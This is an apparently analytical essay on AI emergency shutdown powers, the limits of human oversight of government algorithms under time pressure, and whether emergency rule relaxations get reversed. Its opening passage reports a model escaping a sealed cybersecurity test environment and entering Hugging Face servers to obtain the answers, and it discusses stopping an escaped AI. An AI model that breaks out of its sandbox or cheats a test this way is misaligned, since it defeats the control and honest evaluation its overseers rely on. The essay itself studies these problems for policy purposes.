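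An incident last summer gave these proposals much of their momentum. OpenAI had asked a model to complete a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment without internet access. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes how the model broke out and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, is a sponsor of a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm" (introduction reported in Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

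California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order in September that revived an idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order required experts to consider an emergency shutoff but didn't require companies to build one. The resulting recommendations in November went much further. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

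The shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and developers would have to show beforehand that they could switch their models off. They would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority". A proposed state ballot initiative would separately create a commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

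None of these proposals was law by late November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, objects that they don't define what would trigger a shutdown. This lends some support to Frazier's warning. A governor with a vaguely defined power could threaten to shut down a company for refusing to sell to the state, and the company might give in before any court heard the case.

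But a power to stop one system that its developer won't contain is much narrower than a general state of emergency, and passing a law in advance is different from invoking an emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech on 2 December, but he too was asking Congress for ordinary legislation. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can formally declare one. Existing emergency statutes may not help a president much. An essay from the Civitas Institute, a research centre in Texas, argues that they provide no legal basis for making companies submit models for vetting before release.

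Even a government that ignored the law might fail to stop an AI system. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity. But some of the obstacles are physical. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent incidents backup power kept data centres going after they lost their grid connection. If a company refused to cooperate, the officials' realistic option would be to go to court. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it, and much the same criticism applies to Schmitt's theory.

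Preparing for an emergency might help more than a broad power to act in one. Chinese authorities now treat AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, comparable to epidemics and natural disasters. But Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, find the country's preparations underdeveloped. They suggest that developers commit to safety policies in advance. Governments that use AI need to prepare as well. If hospitals use a model to allocate a drug and the state shuts the model down, someone has to be ready to take over the allocation immediately.

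### Three questions of fact

People who hold the four positions on legal limits disagree partly about values, such as how much a human decision is worth if people die because of it. They also disagree about what would happen in an emergency, and evidence can help resolve that disagreement.

People disagree about whether human oversight works under time pressure. If a doctor with two minutes per patient catches the AI system's serious mistakes, requiring her approval protects patients even at the height of an epidemic. But if she approves nearly everything, the requirement mostly adds delay, and a legislature has to choose between banning the system and judging it by its results.

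People also disagree about whether governments restore the rules they relax in an emergency. Written exceptions are attractive if governments usually do. Otherwise, an exception for AI triage may gradually repeal the limit, and fixed limits look better despite their drawbacks.

The third is whether courts enforce limits when a government pleads necessity. Dyzenhaus's reply to Schmitt relies on judges doing this at least some of the time, and so do most fixed limits and written exceptions. If judges almost never do, Posner and Vermeule are right that the limits depend on politics.

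## Whether human oversight works under time pressure

Most legal safeguards on government AI, including Article 14 of the EU AI Act, rely on a person who can notice the system's mistakes and correct them. Green (2021) examined this assumption in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collecting 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight that any of these policies call for.

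Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were right about three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but many do so to jail people whose scores favored release. Judges also tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

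Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look legitimate. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The promise of a human check had helped justify the system, and the people who did the checking took the blame when it failed. Green supports this argument with cases like Detroit's, but he doesn't measure how often an oversight rule leads an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

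### When people follow wrong advice

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than Green's argument would suggest. They use a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied how the staff responded when a fault caused some of the score's inputs to be miscalculated for a time. The staff overrode many of the mistaken scores, as Green acknowledges. They had real discretion and could look up a family's correct history in the county's records, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*.

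*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven of them read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A hospital would probably stop using a product that was wrong that often, so the experiment is better evidence of how far trust can mislead people than of how often it does.

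People don't simply defer to machines. In experiments in the Netherlands, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. They were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers repeated the test with civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal and didn't find this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. *Just like I thought*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock crime prediction system, also found that people didn't simply defer. The officers followed recommendations that matched their own judgement, and explaining the recommendations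 didn't affect their trust.

A larger experiment tested whether overseers would filter out discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations, some from a fair system and others from a discriminatory one. The professionals followed the recommendations in 55% of cases with either system. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination. Choosing the fair system, however, did reduce gender bias.

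In these experiments, people mostly caught mistakes that conflicted with something they knew independently, and missed mistakes that matched what they believed. A doctor would probably notice if an AI ranking for the scarce antiviral put an obviously dying patient last. She would be less likely to notice if it underrated a group of patients she also tends to underrate.

### Doctors and language models

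Most of the recent experiments use language models, and most of the participants are doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through diagnostic cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only conventional resources. Access to the model didn't significantly improve their reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it were evidently not getting its full benefit.

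Doctors working with AI have had better results in later trials, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises. In one 2026 trial, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

A language model's help can raise doctors' average accuracy while also leading them to make new mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions, first unaided and then after seeing a language model's answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 answers, the doctors corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

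The citations made a large difference in cases where the doctor had been right and the model wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the model's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. But the result is awkward for laws that rely on explanations to help overseers, because a system that is wrong can also cite a source that seems to support its answer.

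Training doesn't seem to eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors who had been taught about AI and were free to ignore the model. They still showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, which reviews the trial.

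Two other trials are more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. They changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 9.1% of these, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that prepared patients' information for specialists in real clinics. The specialists' notes were similar with or without its help, which suggests they weren't copying its assessments. Neither result shows what doctors would do if a system that was usually right developed a serious fault.

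### People with AI against AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments to see whether people and AI do better together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by roughly 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). It did better than people alone where people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger.

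Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers only generative AI and draws 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), which would be about five points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). That would be about three and a half points on the same test. The results vary a lot between experiments. AI agents also did nearly all of the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks.

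This comparison doesn't justify dismissing a government's reviewers. It uses whichever performer did better in the experiment, but a ministry has to choose before it knows which will do better. An average score also gives most errors the same weight, so a reviewer who introduces twenty trivial errors but prevents one death may lower the average and still be worth employing.

Even so, the results are bad news for oversight as a long-term safeguard. Published experiments lag behind the technology (Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout, which is much weaker than today's best models). If combining human and AI judgment tends to reduce accuracy where the AI is stronger, human review will probably reduce accuracy on more tasks as models improve. People also become less watchful when a system is consistently accurate, according to older research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz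 and Samotin, 2026).

### The few tests under time pressure

Very few of these experiments vary how much time people have. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) comes closest to emergency conditions. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In each round they did half of the images under a time limit.

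In about 7% of cases, an expert whose own answer was right switched to a wrong one because of the AI. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts also gave more weight to the AI's estimate when they were short of time. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper by the group that seems to use the same data, measures this reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Reliance rose from 0.49 without a time limit to 0.55 with one. An expert who first thought 40% and saw the AI suggest 60% would settle on about 50% with no limit and 51% under the limit.

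That is a small change. The time limit also made the experts less accurate when they worked alone, and AI advice offset some of that loss. Time pressure therefore increased both the benefit of good advice and the harm from bad advice. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, which matters because emergencies often force hospitals to use junior or redeployed staff.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger but more artificial test. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. Participants answered, received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They had ten seconds for each easier picture and seven for each harder one.

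Participants changed their answers 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds when the advice came from an AI, and 4.1 points more often when it came from a person. So pressure seems to make people rely more on any advice, not just advice from machines. But the harder rounds hid more of the aircraft as well as giving participants less time, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to time pressure. Relying on advice was also fairly sensible when a picture hid a feature that participants needed.

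People with a little knowledge of AI changed their answers most often, in 25% of AI-advised rounds, compared with about 20% for people who knew almost nothing about AI and 16% for those who knew the most. A training course that is too short could therefore make officials trust AI more.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They estimated that, in easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. This is encouraging for military training, although the cadets were volunteers and took the test three years after the public did.

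Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds analysed, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues mention a real case from 1988, when the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew had to make the decision, and under extreme stress they rejected the identification.

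Earlier research on time pressure is mixed too. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. The effect probably depends on the task, especially on how long it takes to check the advice. A person can recheck a picture of an aircraft in two seconds but needs several minutes to reread a patient's history.

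None of these tests can show how a doctor would review rankings in the fourth week of an epidemic. The participants weren't exhausted, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The researchers had also planted far more errors than a good system would make, and rare errors are harder to stay alert for. A new disease may also cause the system to make kinds of errors its reviewers have never seen. Most of these differences suggest that oversight would work worse in a real emergency, but high stakes might also make people more careful, and there is no good measurement of either effect.

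### What happens when cases rise tenfold

Arithmetic is a better guide to one part of the problem. Suppose ten doctors each spend six hours a day reviewing an AI system's recommendations for the antiviral. The time available for each case is

seconds per case = doctors × hours × 3,600 / cases

On an ordinary day with 400 cases, this gives 540 seconds, or nine minutes, per case. The doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues typically took about that long. Now suppose cases rise tenfold, and then three of the doctors fall ill. Opening a file and recording a decision still takes 30 seconds per case.

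| | Ordinary day | Ten times the cases | Ten times the cases, three doctors ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per day | 400 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Doctors | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Seconds per case | 540 | 54 | 38 |
| Seconds left to think | 510 | 24 | 8 |

When cases rise tenfold, the time doctors have to think about each one falls by a factor of 21, because the paperwork for each case takes as long as before. With three doctors ill, the others have about as long to think about each patient as Horowitz and Kahn's participants spent on a picture of an aircraft.

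*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which repeated approval requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly goes wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) similarly argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of work persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle.

The doctors could instead spend nine minutes on each of 400 cases and leave the other 3,600 to the system. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases, or 80 a day, and a doctor catches 60% of mistakes in nine minutes but only 10% in 54 seconds. (These rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for this kind of work.) The doctors would catch 8 mistakes a day by reviewing every case quickly, and about 5 by spending nine minutes on each of 400 random cases. If the hospital could pick out 400 doubtful cases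 that contained half of the mistakes, they would catch 24.

A random sample can also reveal mistakes that share a cause, a benefit these numbers leave out. If the five mistakes all came from incomplete old records, for example, the ministry could correct the system for every patient. Doctors who approve 4,000 files in a hurry are unlikely to see such a pattern. They would probably use their time best by checking a mixture of doubtful cases and random ones. *AutoAnalysis* supports this, since it found that people and AI did better together where they divided the work, although the division may not have caused the improvement.

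A law that requires a doctor's decision for every patient would ban this arrangement. The ministry would have to use the quick review, which under these assumptions catches a third as many mistakes. A named doctor would decide each case, but a doctor who spent 24 seconds on it could hardly explain why she refused the drug.

### What makes oversight real

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who monitors a system and steps in when necessary may protect people better than someone who takes part in every decision as a formality. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) calls oversight effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Researchers broadly agree on the conditions for effective oversight, but they have tested some much better than others.

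A human reviewer needs enough time to intervene. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. Neither skill nor legal authority would have helped the driver at that point. A legal minimum review time per case would do little in an epidemic unless the law also required the agency to stop or reduce its use of the system when it couldn't provide that time.

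Reviewers also need to be able to reject the system's recommendation without being penalized. The law may let a caseworker override the system, but if her manager judges her by how many files she completes, each override counts against her. Nevada's plan to investigate referees' disagreements with its AI tool would have a similar effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking reviewers for written reasons whether they agree or disagree. This removes the incentive to agree, but it takes time, so it would be one of the first things a hospital dropped in an epidemic.

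Information from outside the system helped the staff in Allegheny County, who could compare a faulty score with the family's records. But in the dermatology experiment, the system that gave the doctors an answer also chose their sources. For the antiviral, independent information might mean the patient's chart and a nurse's assessment made before anyone saw the ranking.

A related safeguard is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's answer. Green considers this promising. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that it reduces overreliance but slows people down. In the example above, doctors could do this for 400 cases a day but not 4,000.

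Finally, someone has to measure whether the reviewers catch mistakes. The override rate alone is hard to interpret, since reviewers who override 1% of recommendations may be careless or may have an excellent system. To interpret it, an independent audit has to estimate how often the system is wrong. If the audit finds serious mistakes in 2% of cases, reviewers who override 1% are missing at least half of them. Some of their overrides may also be wrong, so an auditor has to check those too. Green warns against simply demanding more overrides, because an agency that expects its staff to reject a system's advice often should fix the system or stop using it.

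A more direct test is to plant files with known mistakes among the real ones and count how many the reviewers find, while ensuring that no patient is treated on the basis of a planted file. A ministry could do this in an ordinary year at the pace it expects in an epidemic, with 24 seconds per file and some reviewers new to the work. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU AI Act, argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. Green would go further and require an agency to publish such evidence and win public approval before it uses an algorithm. Neither step is likely once the epidemic has begun, so a legislature that wants doctors to be the safeguard would have to require the test beforehand and decide what the ministry must do if the doctors fail.

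## Whether rules relaxed in an emergency are restored

If the doctors failed that test, the health ministry might ask parliament to let the AI system allocate the drug alone until the epidemic ended. People who favour written exceptions expect the doctors to get the decision back afterwards. Governments have so far relaxed very few AI rules during emergencies, so most of the evidence concerns emergency powers in general and a handful of pandemic rules on data and algorithms.

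### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. In the next version of the paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), the figure was 75%.

Erosion here means a substantial fall in a country's scores from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that rates political systems by consulting thousands of experts. The two researchers' summary for general readers, Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), counts 54 such falls and explains that the comparison allowed for differences in economic development and inequality.

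These percentages are relative increases in risk. If a typical democracy had a 2% chance of eroding in an ordinary year (an invented number), its chance during an emergency would be 3.2% or 3.5%, so most emergencies would still do no lasting damage of this kind. But of the democracies whose serious decline coincided with an emergency, 86% eventually collapsed.

It is hard to tell whether states of emergency cause democratic decline or result from it. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. A president who already wants to weaken the courts has a motive to declare an emergency, and an insurgency can damage a democracy even without a declaration.

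After a failed coup in 2016, the government of Turkey's President Erdoğan used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. He had been gathering power for years, so the emergency probably sped up a democratic decline already under way. When the emergency ended in 2018, parliament moved several of its powers into ordinary law for three years, including one to dismiss public employees over alleged links to terrorism, and later extended them.

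### What governments did with pandemic powers

Covid-19 allows a better comparison, because nearly every government faced the same virus within a few months. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) reports that 99 governments had declared a state of emergency by 10 May 2020. The paper scores constitutions from 0 to 1 by how much power the executive gains in an emergency, such as the power to dissolve parliament, censor the media or seize property, and tests what predicted a declaration across 158 countries.

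An extra-power score one tenth of a point higher more than doubled the odds that a government would declare an emergency on a given day, while the number of hospital beds made no detectable difference. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments behaved like "power-maximizers" and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Their estimates contradict the second claim, since governments were also significantly more likely to declare an emergency as infections rose. Governments seem to have responded both to the virus and to the chance of more power.

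Governments that had declared an emergency were not significantly more likely to act against journalists than governments that hadn't. This was the only kind of abuse measured. The 132 recorded incidents included arrests of journalists and the passing of laws against "fake news".

Some governments relied on ordinary decrees instead. Among democracies whose executives had weak decree powers, 79% declared an emergency, compared with 41% to 60% of those with strong decree powers. India imposed a national lockdown and Argentina's president issued about 50 decrees, both without declaring an emergency. In such a country, a law that restored the doctors' role "when the state of emergency ends" would not work, because no state of emergency would have been declared.

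A well-drafted constitution seems to help in some ways. Bjørnskov and Voigt found in earlier work that countries with no emergency provisions in their constitutions declare emergencies more often than countries that have them. Their study of natural disasters, *Emergencies* (2022), also found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, report that unlawful pandemic emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. Better rule of law raised the risk of unlawful behaviour, and so did more permissive emergency provisions. The finding about permissive provisions is a problem for people who favour generous exceptions. Madison's argument for written exceptions suggests that such provisions should lower the risk, because a government with plenty of lawful powers has less need to break the law. The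 finding about the rule of law may partly reflect that governments in such countries have more rules to break. That explanation doesn't work for permissive provisions, which give a government fewer limits to exceed. The pattern might have some other cause, such as a political culture in which people both write permissive provisions and tolerate breaches of them.

In spring 2020, V-Dem judged that 48 countries ran a high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020). A year later, in *Pandemic Backsliding*, it scored 144 countries from 0 to 1 for violations such as discrimination, abusive enforcement, limits on parliament and emergency measures without an end date (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021).

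| Violations of democratic standards | Countries, spring 2020 | Countries, spring 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 19 |

The average violation score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 while the pandemic was still going on. Courts brought about some of the improvement. In Lesotho, the prime minister dissolved parliament in March 2020, the High Court ruled in April that this was illegal, and the country's score later dropped from 0.4 to 0.1. Courts in some other countries went further and made governments withdraw quarantine and testing rules that were useful against the virus, according to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*.

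But Kolvani and colleagues found that many countries still had measures with no end date in mid-2021. Researchers disagree about the lasting effect. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a literature review, cites studies in which the pandemic sped up an existing decline, as in El Salvador and India, and others in which it didn't deepen existing weaknesses, as in the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

Elections resumed quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, only four were held on schedule and many more were postponed. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* reports that governments postponed 80 elections over the two years to February 2022 but held about twice as many on time. No democracy postponed an election between January and August 2020 without agreeing on a new date. Elections have a known date and an opposition that badly wants them held, whereas few people campaign to restore impact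 assessments.

### American emergencies

Congress has tried to make national emergencies expire. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated ones still in force, including the banking emergency Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933, Little writes for History.com. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and made every new emergency lapse after a year unless the president renews it.

Half a century later, The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts about 48 national emergencies. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists renewals of at least 44 in the year to 24 June 2026. The oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979. Three days after the attacks of September 11, George W. Bush declared another. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* that Donald Trump renewed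 it this September.

The one-year limit is weak because the president who uses the powers also renews them. Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that Congress now needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to end an emergency over the president's veto. This puts the burden on those who want to end the emergency. Bruce Ackerman's scheme puts it on those who want to continue the emergency by requiring a larger majority for each renewal.

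The count makes the record look somewhat worse than it is, because most of these emergencies are the basis for sanctions, many of which Congress would probably have authorised anyway. Several emergencies over particular events did end. One that suspended wage rules after Hurricane Katrina lasted two months, and Congress terminated the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023. Joe Biden ended an emergency over the southern border on his first day in office, though Trump reinstated it on his first day back.

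According to Diamond, Trump issued about as many non-sanctions emergency orders in the first year of his second term as any president since 2000 had issued in a whole presidency. One declared a national energy emergency, which agencies have used to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews. Trump extended it in January without further explanation.

A US president can use nearly 100 statutory powers just by declaring a national emergency. If Congress let agencies skip testing AI systems "during a national emergency", they could skip it at any time, because the country has been under at least one continuously since 1979. To prevent this, the exception would have to name the kind of emergency it covers.

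### The ratchet

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, made the best-known general argument that governments don't fully restore the rules they relax in an emergency. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he described a ratchet in which government grows during a war or depression and shrinks afterward, but stays larger than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued.

He gave several reasons. New agencies acquire staff and clients who lobby to keep them. Court rulings that uphold an emergency measure become precedents for the next one. Above all, people get used to the new arrangement and stop thinking of it as exceptional. In 1917, for instance, Congress gave the president powers over trade with enemy countries, and Roosevelt relied on them in 1933 to close American banks in peacetime. American employers still withhold income tax from wages, a practice that began in 1943 to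 help pay for the Second World War.

The argument has two weaknesses. Nobody can observe how large government would have become without the crisis, and Sweden built one of the world's largest public sectors even though it stayed out of both world wars. Many emergency controls also disappeared. The United States closed its wartime censorship office in 1945 and ended nearly all rationing and price controls within about two years. Posner and Vermeule, who deny that emergency measures generally outlast emergencies, can point to cases like these.

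The difference between rationing and tax withholding may be a better guide to AI than the overall size of government. Rationing needed thousands of local boards and irritated shoppers. Withholding was cheap once employers had set it up, most workers barely noticed it, and it brought the Treasury a steady income. An AI triage system would be more like withholding, because once the ministry had paid to install it, running it would probably cost less than bringing the doctors back.

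### Rules that governments restored themselves

After relaxing rules on data and software during the pandemic, some governments restored them with little resistance, some kept the new arrangement, and some backed down because people objected.

The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to answer a person who asks to see, correct or delete their data. In May 2020 the Hungarian government issued a decree that suspended requests under Articles 15 to 22, including those about the protection from automated decisions, where authorities were processing the data to fight COVID-19. The month would begin only when the state of danger (the Hungarian term for this kind of emergency) ended, at a date not yet known.

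The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data regulators, responded in a statement on 2 June. It accepted that a country can restrict these rights in an emergency under Article 23 of the GDPR. But it said that a pandemic alone was not a sufficient reason, and that a restriction without a precise time limit didn't let people foresee how the law would affect them. The board had no power to strike the decree down.

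The state of danger ended on 18 June, and the decree lapsed with it. The first wave had passed by then, so the board's criticism may have made little difference. This barely counts as a restored rule, because the government declared a new state of danger in November and again gave public bodies longer to answer freedom of information requests. In May 2022 it replaced the pandemic emergency with one over the war in Ukraine. If the November decree had also suspended the GDPR rights, people could have waited years for an answer.

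The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restored its rules in a much more orderly way. In April 2020 it let companies distribute low-risk software for treating psychiatric disorders without the usual clearance, since patients couldn't easily see a therapist. After the public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, companies had 180 days, until 7 November, to apply for ordinary clearance or stop distributing the products. They knew the date and the procedure in advance, and the agency still had the staff who normally reviewed such applications.

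### Powers that became permanent

France provides an example of the opposite result, in a response to terrorism rather than the pandemic. After the attacks of January 2015, parliament let the intelligence services run algorithms over communications data to detect patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. The algorithms' output was only advisory, and identifying a person behind a suspicious pattern required separate authorisation. Because the power was new and intrusive, parliament set it to expire at the end of 2018.

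The first algorithm started running only in late 2017. As the end date approached, the services could reasonably say that they needed more time to learn whether it worked, and parliament extended the power. It extended the power again in 2020 and made it permanent in 2021. The sunset clause forced parliament to debate the power several times, but the lack of evidence became a reason to keep it, though it could equally have justified ending it.

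England restored its usual rule on sharing confidential patient information but kept a supplier it had hired during the emergency. In March 2020 the health secretary issued notices requiring NHS bodies to share this information for purposes connected with Covid-19, and NHS England hired the American software company Palantir, initially for £1, to help run a database for planning the response. The notices expired in June 2022. In November 2023 a group led by Palantir won a contract worth up to £330 million to provide a permanent data platform for the health service.

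NHS England held a competition for the later contract, and a health service has good reasons to want its data in one place. But Palantir entered with more than three years' experience of NHS data, gained through an emergency arrangement. It kept that experience after the pandemic notices expired, so a lawyer who checked only the notices would miss the more lasting change.

### The exam algorithm

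England's 2020 exam results are the clearest case of people forcing a government to drop an algorithm. A-level grades, which largely decide pupils' university places, normally come from exams marked by examiners. The government cancelled the exams in March, and Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject.

Teachers tend to be optimistic, so Ofqual standardised their estimates. For each subject in a school, its model predicted a spread of grades from the school's results in recent years, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams. Ofqual then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If the model predicted one A and three Bs for a class of twenty, the top-ranked pupil got the A and the next three got Bs, whatever grades their teacher had estimated. A brilliant pupil could therefore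 miss out on a top grade because earlier pupils at the school had never got one.

Pupils in very small classes were an exception. They kept their teacher's estimate because past results are a poor guide to how such small groups will perform. Private schools have more of these classes. The share of entries graded A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by about 2 points at comprehensives.

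Pupils received their grades on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' estimates, mostly by one grade, and raised 2.2%. Pupils protested outside the education ministry, lawyers prepared challenges, and Scotland had already dropped a similar system. On 17 August the government gave every pupil the teacher's estimate unless the algorithm's grade was higher.

Ofqual had argued that the grades were not solely automated decisions under the GDPR, since teachers had supplied the rankings. That argument is at least plausible in law, but it did not calm the public. Teachers had taken part in the process but could not correct the result.

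The replacement also caused problems. The share of A-level entries across the United Kingdom graded A or above rose from about 25% in 2019 to nearly 39%, and some universities had far more qualified applicants than places. The algorithm lasted four days after the results came out, but fully restoring the old system took three years. Exams returned in 2022, and grades came close to their 2019 level in 2023.

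### Singapore's contact tracing data

Public anger had a more mixed effect in Singapore. In March 2020, the government launched TraceTogether, a phone app that recorded which other users had been nearby. In June, a minister assured the public that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. By the end of the year, nearly four in five residents were using the app or an equivalent token.

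In January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Singapore's criminal procedure law already let them demand any data they needed, and they had used this power once, in a murder case. The minister who gave the original assurance said he hadn't thought of that law at the time. The limit people believed in had been a promise with no legal force, so no rule had to be relaxed for the police to get the data.

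After an outcry, parliament passed a law in February that let the police use the data only for seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape. Officials who misused the data could go to prison. The law also required the government to stop collecting the data and delete it once it was no longer needed for the pandemic. Critics could fairly complain that parliament had written into law the police access that the government had earlier ruled out, but that access was much narrower than under the old police power.

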